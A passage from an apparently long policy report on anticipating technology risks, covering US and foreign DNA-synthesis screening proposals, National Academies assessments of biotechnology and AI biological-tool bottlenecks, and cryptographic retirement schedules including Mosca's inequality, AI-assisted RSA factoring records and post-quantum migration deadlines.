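
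### The bills before Congress

A law would be harder to undo and could reach people who receive no federal money. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the rules would apply to every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and tests by people posing as bad customers. It also lists a proposal to direct NIST to develop technical standards and another to make federal agencies buy only from suppliers that screen orders.

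Some companies that would have to comply with the Senate bill support it. Senator Cotton's office names Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's endorsers. Their support makes commercial sense, because a supplier that screens voluntarily bears a cost that some competitors avoid.

GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed in June, also calls for mandatory screening and would extend the requirement to synthesizer makers. Its signatories grant that the evidence about the present is mixed but consider the trend clear, which is the forward-looking position in the debate over uplift. If the feared improvements never come, acting early will only have added a little to the price of DNA.

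NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would issue rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. Even on that schedule, binding rules would probably not apply to private buyers until 2028, about when the forecasters expect the first 5,000-base-pair machine.

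### Britain and the European Union

Britain, like the United States, began with voluntary guidance. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published guidance on synthetic nucleic acids in October 2024, and its advice on benchtop machines largely matches the 2023 American guidance. In 2025 the British government named mandatory screening a priority. IFP reports a British cost-benefit estimate that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would avoid £3.50 of harm from pandemics, for a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The estimated benefit depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, both of which are uncertain.

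The European Union has included screening in its Biotech Act, a package that otherwise mostly removes regulation. New Zealand has also introduced legislation. None of these mandates was in effect when IFP surveyed the field in June 2026. The American policy of November is the furthest advanced in some respects because it has dates, penalties and a testing body, but it is narrower than a law covering all sales.

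American rules may have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the US market could lead suppliers in other countries to screen orders even without a treaty. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. The incentive is weaker for suppliers whose customers don't need US funding.

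### Controlling the DNA instead of the AI's answers

Some biosecurity specialists think DNA synthesis is the best point at which to stop an attacker. IFP and its research partners spent several months comparing it with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, including common laboratory equipment, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also shows who is buying and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes shows only who is buying. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, because it is difficult to make.

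Screening also works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a library. This matters for the choice of baseline, because screening doesn't depend on which AI model is best this month or whether its developer can still withdraw it. It can be narrower than an AI filter, because a supplier looks for particular sequences rather than judging whether a question is innocent.

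The hypothetical two-stage project from earlier illustrates how the two kinds of control compare. With better equipment, 5% of people succeeded without AI and 15% succeeded with it. Suppose either that screening stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, or that safeguards halve the AI system's help with planning. All the numbers are again invented.

| Controls | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
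|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 3.0 | 10 points |
| Screening | 2.5% | 7.5% | 3.0 | 5 points |
| AI safeguards | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points |
| Both | 2.5% | 5% | 2.0 | 2.5 points |

Either control halves what the AI system adds. Screening also protects against people who never use AI, so the total risk is lower. But the ratio stays at 3.0, as it did with the better equipment. The two controls work on different stages, so together they reduce risk more than either does alone.

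The comparison assumes that screening stops half of the attempts, but there is currently reason to doubt this. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Experts disputed its methods, though IFP says several unpublished studies support the general finding. In IFP's model, partial screening achieves very little until 50–60% of suppliers take part, after which the benefit rises quickly. IFP therefore aims for more than 80% of companies to take part by 2030, including those that sell benchtop devices. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) restated that target for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, the day after the new US policy came out.

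Western national laws alone could not bring screening coverage to 80%. By IFP's count, 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. If all American and European suppliers screened and no others did, coverage would be 36%, still in the range where the model shows little benefit. Adding China would bring it to 69%. These shares count companies, and the large ones presumably fill far more orders than the small ones. Leading suppliers in China and elsewhere already screen voluntarily, so actual coverage doesn't depend on laws alone, but reaching 80% would still require Chinese cooperation.

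IFP uses an example from car theft to answer the objection that one careless supplier undoes the work of the rest. American cities that introduced LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car, saw thefts fall sharply although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected. The analogy gives only limited support for deterrence in DNA screening. A car thief takes the risk again with every car, so even a small chance of arrest adds up over a career, while someone planning a single attack might accept it once. IFP's own model seems to account for this difference, as it requires far more than 2% coverage. American policy also reduces the uncertainty that this kind of deterrence relies on. IFP advised against telling the public which suppliers screen, but HHS will publish a list of certified suppliers because grant holders need to know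 where they may buy.

Benchtop machines make the comparison with AI closer. A synthesizer sold without any link to a screening service resembles an open-weight model, because the seller can't control what people later do with it. This loss of control is not quite as permanent, since nobody can copy a machine for free and its owner has to keep buying chemicals, some of which only the manufacturer sells. Screening those purchases, as the 2023 guidance recommended, would give manufacturers some influence over machines they have already sold. But manufacturers don't always know where their machines go. One that reviewed its own sales in 2021 found that distributors and resellers had sold some of its products into embargoed countries.

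An AI company can decide on its own to tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, so it can act faster than the US government, which will have taken 17 years to move from its first screening guidance to a binding rule if that rule takes full effect in 2027. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and none who work full-time on benchtop machines. Screening does not address chemical weapons, and Gronvall regards it as only one of many tools against pandemics, alongside vaccines and better-prepared hospitals.

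For these reasons, AI developers remain responsible for controlling what their models output, even if there is a good case for controlling DNA. A developer that relies on screening when it assesses its own model depends on suppliers and governments it doesn't control, and the events of 2025 and 2026 show that the rules can lapse while the model stays in use. Existing trials don't measure this dependence. In the Active Site trial, for example, the DNA was already in the laboratory, so no supplier checked an order. To estimate risk from such a result, an evaluator has to account for the chance that a supplier would have refused the order, which differs between countries and will probably change again after October 2027.

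## The US National Academies' lists of technical bottlenecks

The forecasters put dates on the next DNA synthesizers, but progress in biotechnology as a whole is much harder to date than progress in one kind of machine. Two expert committees of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the US government on science, assessed the dangers of biotechnology without trying to date its progress. They judged what people could do at the time, then listed the technical obstacles whose removal would change that judgement.

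The first committee presented the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) at a public briefing on 19 June 2018 (Denton 2018, *NASEM Report*). Synthetic biology means building organisms or modifying existing ones. The Department of Defense had asked which dangers might arise, how soon, and what could reduce them. The committee replied that it was "impossible to predict precisely when these developments might occur" and gave the department a list of things to monitor. The think tank CNAS (2024) later called it "a fool's errand" to try to predict exactly how and when catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology will develop.

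### How the 2018 committee ranked its concerns

The committee considered 12 capabilities that an attacker might gain from synthetic biology and discussed four factors for each:

- **Usability of the technology** covers the obstacles to using it and whether other technologies could make it more powerful.
- **Usability as a weapon** covers production and delivery, the likely number of casualties, and how confident an attacker could be of the result.
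- **Requirements of actors** covers the expertise, resources and size of organization that an attack would take.
- **Potential for mitigation** covers the defenders' ability to prevent an attack, recognize it, trace it and limit the damage.

The committee rated its level of concern under each factor. Two of the capabilities show how the ratings work:

| Factor | Re-creating known viruses | Creating new pathogens |
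|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | High | Low |
| Usability as a weapon | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Requirements of actors | Medium | Low |
| Potential for mitigation | Medium-low | Medium-high |

"Low" in the third row means few attackers could meet the requirements, so the concern is lower. "Medium-high" in the last row means defenders would have trouble coping. Overall, the committee put re-creating known viruses in the highest of five groups and creating new pathogens in the second lowest.

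The separate ratings are more useful than the overall ranking for looking ahead. New pathogens ranked low because hardly anyone could make them, not because they would do little harm. Their other two ratings are already medium-high, so if a later technology removed that obstacle, the capability would presumably move towards the top of the list.

The National Academies committee reached its ranking by discussion, without a formula, and saw no classified intelligence. The ranking doesn't measure marginal risk, because the committee did not consider whether an attacker could get the same result by an older method, such as theft from a laboratory.

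A relative ranking can also miss changes over time. If all 12 capabilities became easier at the same rate, the total danger would grow but the order would stay the same.

### The obstacles on the 2018 list

For 11 of the 12 capabilities, the committee named at least one bottleneck and a development that might remove it. The exception would have required a harmful trait to spread through many human generations, which the committee considered impractical. Most of the bottlenecks were gaps in knowledge about, for example, what an organism needs to live or how its genes produce complex traits. The rest concerned construction (including the assembly of long pieces of DNA), production at scale, or delivery.

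The committee marked the developments that it expected commercial demand to drive. These marks are useful even without dates, because companies and medical researchers will pursue those developments whether or not anyone wants a weapon. A government therefore can't count on the corresponding bottlenecks lasting just because few people have malicious reasons to remove them.

None of the developments in the table was an advance in AI. But the committee warned that progress might come from outside synthetic biology, and that nobody could say what the next fundamental breakthrough would be. It added, in a note that has since proved important, that some trial-and-error methods might get past a bottleneck without much explicit knowledge of the biology.

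### What the 2025 committee thought AI could do

The second committee studied AI-enabled biological tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data such as DNA sequences. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Halstead explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* why these tools need separate treatment from chatbots. People usually worry that chatbots will help novices do what experts already can, but some biological tools might help experts do what nobody can do yet.

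The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025) assessed three possible misuses of biological tools and excluded chatbots. The committee used ∆AI to denote the capability uplift from a tool, but it ran no trial and relied on published research and expert presentations.

The committee concluded that existing tools could design simple biological molecules, including toxins, though the harm would probably remain local. The tools might be able to model a few features related to how dangerous an existing pathogen is, but with serious limitations. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch. The committee thought that developments leading to that ability would bring the largest AI-enabled increase in the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

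Many of the limits came from a lack of data. AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. No comparable dataset exists for the traits that make a virus dangerous. One database holds more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, but scientists have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. Without those measurements, developers can't train a model to connect the genome sequences with the virus's traits.

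Other limits came from laboratory work. AI tools help people choose what to make, but someone still has to make it and test whether it works. Even for the harmless viruses that doctors use in gene therapy, where the data is comparatively good, researchers have AI generate many designs and then test them in rounds to find the few that function. The National Academies committee also suggested that viral evolution might remain unpredictable even with the best AI tools and the fastest computers. If so, better data would remove only some of the obstacles to predicting how a new virus would behave.

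### Watching the data

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, under which officials would watch for particular datasets and AI capabilities and run a further check when one appeared. For example, if researchers clearly linked the genetic sequences of viruses to the severity of disease, officials should test whether AI models could predict severity. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, they should assess the risk of weapons development.

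Data come first in this scheme because developers need them before they can train a model. A new dataset may therefore give earlier warning than a test of the finished model, though it doesn't show how much earlier. The National Academies committee acknowledged that no method exists for determining how much data a given ability requires, which may be why its examples refer to "robust" datasets and "clear" associations without giving numbers.

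The triggers on this list mostly lead to an assessment rather than a restriction, so a false alarm would mainly take up officials' time. Restrictions based on what a tool might do are more disruptive. AlphaFold 3's developers had planned to block the design of certain viral sequences, and at first they shut out vaccine researchers working on mpox, who got access only after several weeks.

The same committee wanted the government to fund large, well-organized biological datasets, which would help vaccine developers too. The government might therefore pay for the data whose appearance is meant to be a warning. A funding agency could then do the assessment before the data exist, an advantage the government lacks with most technologies.

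### What has changed since

The table compares the main items on the two lists with the situation in 2026. The first four rows and the sixth draw on *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*. The fifth draws on NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, and the last on *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026).

| Development | List | Situation in 2026 |
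|---|---|---|
| Better commercial DNA synthesis | 2018 | Modest progress in gene-length services over a decade |
| Assembling longer DNA | 2018 | One company now makes pieces of up to 50,000 letters |
| Knowing what an organism needs to live | 2018 | Nobody fully understands any natural cell |
| AI design of something that replicates | 2025 | A model has generated virus genomes, some of which worked in the laboratory |
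| Predicting a virus's traits from its sequence | Both | Models still struggle with cases unlike their training data |
| Designs that hardly need testing | 2025 | Testing is still a bottleneck |
| Better automated laboratories | 2025 | Automation is helping to spread capabilities beyond state programmes |

The fourth row shows the clearest change. In March 2025 the committee found no tool that could design a virus from scratch and no dataset to train one on. Stanford University reports that Evo 2, a model trained on natural DNA sequences, can now generate virus genomes, some of which are viable.

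This doesn't mean that AI can design a pandemic. Many viruses infect only bacteria, and a genome that works is a long way from one that spreads between people. The committee's broader conclusion, that AI tools could not yet provide a transmissible agent with pandemic potential, may well still hold. But the result may meet one of the committee's conditions for an assessment, which was that a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate. If only some of the genomes work, officials could disagree about whether the condition has been met. Since meeting it would only lead to an assessment, it seems better to carry one out than to argue about the word "predictably".

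The expected early warning signs would not have helped much here. The committee's example datasets matched viral sequences with the severity or spread of disease, but Evo 2's developers used natural DNA sequences, which the committee had listed as an exception to the general scarcity of good data. The 2018 trigger would have been no better. That committee told officials to watch for increased knowledge of what makes a virus viable, but a model can now produce viable genomes even though no scientist can look at an entirely new sequence and say exactly what it will do. The 2018 note raised a similar possibility, that people might get past a bottleneck without understanding it.

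Another change concerns who can use the tools. In 2025 the committee thought that misusing them still required some expertise. It considered whether AI agents might one day reduce the need for tacit knowledge, but it did not include ease of use among the four developments it singled out for monitoring. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that AI coding agents have since lowered the barriers to computational biology. The 2018 framework covers this change under the requirements of actors, but someone would have to apply the framework again to record it. The 2025 committee recommended the framework for future assessments but did not redo the ranking of the 12 capabilities.

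The need for physical work has changed least. In late 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* still stressed that someone has to synthesize and evaluate an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical value.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to regulate advanced AI models and autonomous laboratories that exceed set thresholds for computing power and biological capability, "independently or when combined". Including combinations matters because separate thresholds for models and laboratories could miss the kind of combined effect that the figures from the novice trial suggested. The Belfer Center also recommends creating a federal office for biological data and tightening access to the riskiest datasets. This would turn the 2025 committee's early warning into a means of control.

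Much of the Belfer Center's advice doesn't depend on which bottleneck is overcome first. The center recommends wastewater monitoring, genetic sequencing that can detect any pathogen, and a fund that releases emergency money automatically. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so the spending would bring some benefit even if the feared technology never arrived.

### Gradual change

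A trigger works best when a capability appears suddenly. NTI describes the recent period as refinement without fundamental shifts, which is reassuring over a single month but less so over several years.

The 2025 committee's concern about designs that need almost no laboratory testing shows the difficulty. If each design has a probability *p* of working, a researcher has to test 1/*p* designs on average to find one that works. For antibody drugs, Stanford University reports that older laboratory methods succeed with fewer than 1% of candidates, while an AI model called Chai-2 reached 16% in July 2025.

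At 1%, a researcher needs 100 tests on average. At 16% the number is about six, and at 100% it is one. Going from 1% to 16% therefore saves about 94 tests, and going the rest of the way saves only five more. A trigger that went off when testing became unnecessary would respond after nearly all the work had already disappeared. (An antibody is a single protein, far simpler than a virus, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and say nothing about pathogens.)

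Officials could set several thresholds, for instance at 100, 30 and 10 tests. They could also compare each year with a fixed starting point. Reviewers who compare the present only with their last review have the same problem as developers who compare each model only with the best existing one. NTI published one scan in March 2026 and the next that spring, and found steady, incremental progress between them, as one would expect over two or three months. Teran, who wrote the spring scan, notes that individual advances may seem incremental, but "their combined trajectory is significant". NTI's *Risky Business* describes capabilities in this area as advancing faster than many experts expected. The 2018 ranking would make a good fixed point because it is public and dated, and it gives reasons under each factor.

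### Who keeps watch

A list of bottlenecks without dates is useful only while someone keeps checking it. Almost seven years passed between the two National Academies reports, and a committee has no duty to keep monitoring once its report is finished. The 2025 committee assigned the monitoring to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Seventeen months later, in August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still recommending that Congress empower a body such as CAISI to set standards for biological risk assessment. CAISI may be doing some of this work privately, but its published tests of open-weight models do not amount to monitoring biological data or laboratory automation.

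Halstead proposed a more modest routine in a post for GovAI, apparently in 2024. Governments would list dangerous capabilities and estimate how much risk a tool with each one would create. They would then regularly review published research to see which released tools appeared to have any of these capabilities. Depending on the findings, they could order more thorough assessments, issue voluntary guidance or introduce new rules.

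He relies on published research mainly for safety. Testers can ask a chatbot for dangerous information that experts already have and compare its answers with what is known. To test whether a biological tool can design something new and dangerous, they might have to create the design and make it in a laboratory. A literature review produces no such design and costs much less.

It also suits the way people develop these tools. Only a handful of companies make the leading chatbots, but many research groups in different countries make biological tools, often cheaply. Training compute is a less reliable sign of danger for biological tools than for chatbots, so a rule based on it alone could miss a risky tool. The Belfer Center's thresholds partly deal with this by including biological capability.

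Halstead wanted governments to keep the results private, because a list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. This is sensible, but outsiders could not tell whether a government had carried out a review or ignored its findings. A government could publish the date of each private review and the categories it covered, without naming any tool. NTI's scans are a public alternative. NTI consults about 10 to 20 experts for each scan and invites earlier participants back for continuity. A working group then reviews the draft. Returning participants are better placed to notice slow change, though a group that small will have gaps in its expertise.

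Either kind of review finds a danger only after someone has published evidence of it. Halstead notes that the vast majority of leading biological tools are open source, so by then it will usually be too late to withdraw the tool. The government could still restrict the data used to build the next tool or tighten the checks on DNA orders. Halstead wanted those checks to be mandatory without waiting for the first review.

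## Retiring cryptographic algorithms before they are broken

The National Academies' committees declined to put dates on technical progress. Cryptographers are just as unsure about future technology, but their standards bodies still set dates for retiring encryption algorithms. They often announce these dates ten years ahead, usually before anyone can break the algorithm.

Cryptographers look ahead because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it later. A message crosses networks that its sender doesn't control, and anyone who records it can wait for better tools. The sender can't recall the copy or encrypt it again. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft plan from NIST, calls this threat "harvest now, decrypt later".

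Cryptographers worry most about a large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key and check each other's digital signatures. RSA, the best-known public-key system, relies on the fact that anyone can multiply two large prime numbers but nobody has a fast way to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both. No such machine was known to exist in June 2026, when *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), by the director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies that one might appear in the coming decade.

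### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time must switch algorithms well before the machine arrives. His reasoning fits in one line:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to move to a new algorithm, and z is the number of years until an attacker has a capable quantum computer. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed while it must still stay secret.

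Suppose x = 10, y = 7 and z = 15. Then x + y is 17, two more than z. The organization keeps using the old algorithm for seven years. A message it sends at the end of that period must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker who copied it can read it in year 15. Messages sent before year 5 are safe because they no longer need to be secret when the machine arrives. To protect every message, the organization would have to finish switching algorithms within five years.

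The answer depends heavily on x. The table keeps y at 7 and z at 15.

| Years of secrecy needed (x) | Latest safe end of the migration (z − x) | What a seven-year migration exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 15 | Nothing |
| 8 | Year 7 | Nothing |
| 10 | Year 5 | Messages from years 5 to 7 |
| 20 | Five years ago | Messages from the past five years and the next seven |

The first row describes most digital signatures. An attacker who wants to log in to a bank with a forged signature needs the quantum computer on the day of the login, so old recordings don't help. In the last row, even an instant migration would come too late for data that attackers have already copied.

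Defenders have more control over y than over the other two numbers, and it is usually large. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts software bugs, which a company can patch once somebody finds them, with broken cryptographic foundations, whose replacements generally take years to develop. Moody and colleagues estimate that a new standard takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use, because companies have to build the algorithm into products and customers have to buy and install them. NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, in August 2024. By that estimate, the migration would end between 2034 and 2044. If a capable quantum computer arrives within ten years of Vought's memo, a migration that ends in much of that range would be too late even for data that needs no lasting secrecy.

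### Calculating the cost of an attack

Cryptographers can estimate when an algorithm will become unsafe against ordinary computers by counting the steps in an attack. An algorithm has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k steps, so each extra bit doubles the work.

Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul used this in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) to calculate how long a key should be in any future year. They started from DES, an American cipher with a 56-bit key, and assumed that it was adequate for commercial use in 1982. They also assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. To be as safe in year Y as DES was in 1982, a cipher then needs a key of

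56 + (Y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10) bits

For 2020 the result is 85.1 bits, which Lenstra and Verheul rounded up to 86. RSA needs much longer keys, because factoring a number takes far fewer steps than trying every possible key of the same length. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better mathematics would also halve the computation needed for factoring every 18 months. They recommended RSA keys of at least 1,028 bits for 2002, 1,369 for 2010 and 1,881 for 2020.

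Anyone who disagrees with one of these assumptions can change it and recalculate. But the formula only extends trends, so it has no term for a quantum computer or a sudden discovery that makes one algorithm much weaker.

### NIST's dates and the retirement of SHA-1

NIST turned similar calculations into rules. In 2005 its key management guide, SP 800-57, allowed 80-bit security through 2010 and 112-bit security through 2030, levels that correspond to RSA keys of 1,024 and 2,048 bits. In January 2011, NIST relaxed the first deadline in a companion document, SP 800-131A, which let agencies keep creating signatures with 1,024-bit keys at their own risk through 2013, but not after. The 2020 edition of SP 800-57 kept the 2030 date. NIST proposed a new version of SP 800-131A in October 2024.

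SHA-1 was retired after a discovery interrupted the trend. It is a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers the fingerprint, so a forger who can make two files with the same fingerprint can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other. The National Security Agency designed SHA-1 so that making two such files would take about 2^80 steps. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu found an attack that took 2^69 steps, about 2,000 times fewer. The attack still required too much computation to be practical, but NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most signatures by the end of 2010, a date it later moved to 2013.

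Websites were slower to drop SHA-1, and estimates of the attack's price influenced when they did. In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier published a projection by Jesse Walker of Intel, who expected a collision (two files with the same fingerprint) to cost about $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. In October 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin calculated that renting the computers would cost only $75,000 to $120,000, a price Walker's projection did not reach until about 2019, roughly four years too late. The companies that issue website certificates were then considering a proposal to allow SHA-1 for another year, and its sponsors withdrew it after the new estimate came out.

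Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. The next month, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first public collision. Microsoft didn't start blocking SHA-1 certificates in its browsers until May. NIST doesn't expect to end the last permitted uses of SHA-1 until the end of 2030.

### The factoring record of September 2026

The public record for factoring gives another way to compare forecasts with events. RSA's inventors and their company published large numbers as challenges, with prizes of up to $200,000, according to Scientific American. The contest is long over, but people still compete to factor the remaining numbers.

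The table compares the work needed for factoring, using the standard estimate for the best known method on ordinary computers. The estimate is proportional to exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)), where N is the number to factor. It leaves out practical details, so the ratios are rough.

| Size of number | First public factorization | Estimated work (829 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | December 2009 | 0.16 |
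| 829 bits | February 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | None | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | None | 230 billion |

The factoring record stood for more than six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, credits the 862-bit result to Eric Lu. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Lu, who works at the AI company Cognition, used its coding agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of these processors. This is plausible because, by the estimate above, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work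 as the one he factored. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, similarly puts an 862-bit key at about 74 bits of security, six fewer than the 80 that NIST assigns to 1,024-bit RSA, which implies that a 1,024-bit key takes 64 times as much work to break.

The work behind the record had grown only about sixfold from 2009 to 2020, much more slowly than computers improved, so the record had probably fallen well behind what a determined group could do. Few people had a reason to spend months of expert labour on the software. AI agents made that labour cheap, and six years of progress in processors accounted for the rest of the gain, which involved no mathematical breakthrough. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of the gain was uplift from AI.

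In 2000 the computer scientist Richard Brent fitted a curve to earlier factoring records and predicted that someone would factor a 768-bit number by 2010 and a 1,024-bit number by 2018. The first prediction was almost exactly right, but his curve reaches 896 bits in 2014, 12 years before Weis did. Expecting progress too soon is harmless if it leads people to retire a key early. The lack of a public result is weak evidence of safety, because two people with AI agents closed part of the gap between the forecast and the record in a few weeks.

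NIST had disallowed 1,024-bit keys almost 13 years earlier. That lead time was enough to protect a message from 2013 that had to stay secret for ten years, at least against the organizations Weis had in mind. A message that had to stay secret for 20 years is now at risk if somebody kept a copy. Both messages had the same official cut-off date, but under Mosca's inequality the second would have had an earlier one.

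### Estimates of the quantum computer required

To estimate when a quantum computer could break RSA, researchers need to know how large the machine must be and how fast such machines are growing. Estimates of the required size have fallen sharply. In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2,000-bit number in about a day would take roughly a billion physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours to factor a 2,048-bit number. In May 2025 Gidney published a design that needs fewer than a million qubits and takes less than a week.

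Gidney made the same assumptions about hardware in 2025 as in 2019, so the 20-fold reduction came entirely from better methods. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, though it requires connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build.

Such reductions can shorten z considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of usable qubits in the best machine doubles every two years. A 20-fold reduction in the number required saves 4.3 doublings, so a machine able to break the algorithm would arrive almost nine years sooner. In the earlier example, z would drop from 15 to about 6, and the seven-year migration would end after the machine arrived. A forecaster tracking only hardware would miss this change.

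Mosca estimated a 1-in-7 chance that quantum computers would defeat 2,048-bit RSA by 2026 and a 1-in-2 chance by 2031, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Quantum Computers to Soon Threaten the Web’s Security*. No publicly known machine had done it by early December 2026. He had given that outcome a 6-in-7 chance, so it is weak evidence of whether his forecast was good. If his numbers were right, the chance that it happens by 2031, given that it hasn't yet, is (1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7), or about 42%.

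Experts still disagree widely about when the threat will arrive. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) links to coverage of forecasts for the threat to Bitcoin that range from five to seven years up to 20 to 40 years. An organization can use the inequality without settling this dispute. If its x and y add up to 17 years, it only needs to decide whether it can accept the chance that z is less than 17.

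### The post-quantum schedules

In 2022 a US presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography. An executive order of 22 June 2026 brought the date forward by four to five years for the most important civilian systems (Federal Register, 2026). NIST published the final version of its transition plan, IR 8547, on 27 October. The military and intelligence networks that the government calls national security systems follow a separate schedule, the National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0.

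| Schedule | Applies to | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14412 (June 2026) | High-value and high-impact civilian federal systems | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| NIST IR 8547 (final October 2026) | Algorithms in NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| CNSA 2.0 (2022, updated December 2024) | National security systems | New purchases from 2027, network equipment by 2030, most other products by 2033, everything by 2035 |

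The executive order puts key establishment before signatures because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but can't do the same with logins. Under Vought's instructions, agencies must also prioritize systems with data they expect to still be sensitive in 2030. That amounts to planning for a code-breaking quantum computer by 2030, even though his estimate of when one will arrive covers the whole coming decade.

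gHale (2026), in *Roadmap to Quantum Transition*, quotes the NIST mathematician Dustin Moody on the difference between disallowing an algorithm and leaving it available "at the user's own risk". In the 2024 draft of IR 8547, the 2030 deprecation covered only keys with 112 bits of security. The final version extends it to all approved sizes of RSA and elliptic-curve keys, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. This makes sense, since a longer RSA key adds little protection against a quantum computer. But the plan also relaxes an older rule. Under SP 800-57, 112-bit keys were to become unacceptable after 2030, whereas agencies may now use them at their own risk until 2035 in less critical systems. NIST wanted to spare those agencies from moving first to longer RSA keys and then again to post-quantum ones.

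The new dates will be hard to meet. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes NIST as writing that they "leave little margin". EconoTimes reports that government auditors examined 24 agencies in October and found that none had fully carried out three preparatory practices. National security systems are also short of time. According to Mondaq, all new purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, but slides by Stern (2026) from March show that the military planned to set up the root of its quantum-resistant certificate system only that year.

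The NSA announced CNSA 2.0 before anyone had proved that a capable quantum computer could be built, and told the owners of national security systems to plan and budget in case one "becomes an achievable reality". Other governments have come to the same view. Coker reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems.

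### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Planners had mainly prepared for better quantum computers, but in late 2026 AI models began to find new mathematical attacks. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's work on lattice problems, which underlie the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The papers include a quantum attack on the type of lattice that both standards use.

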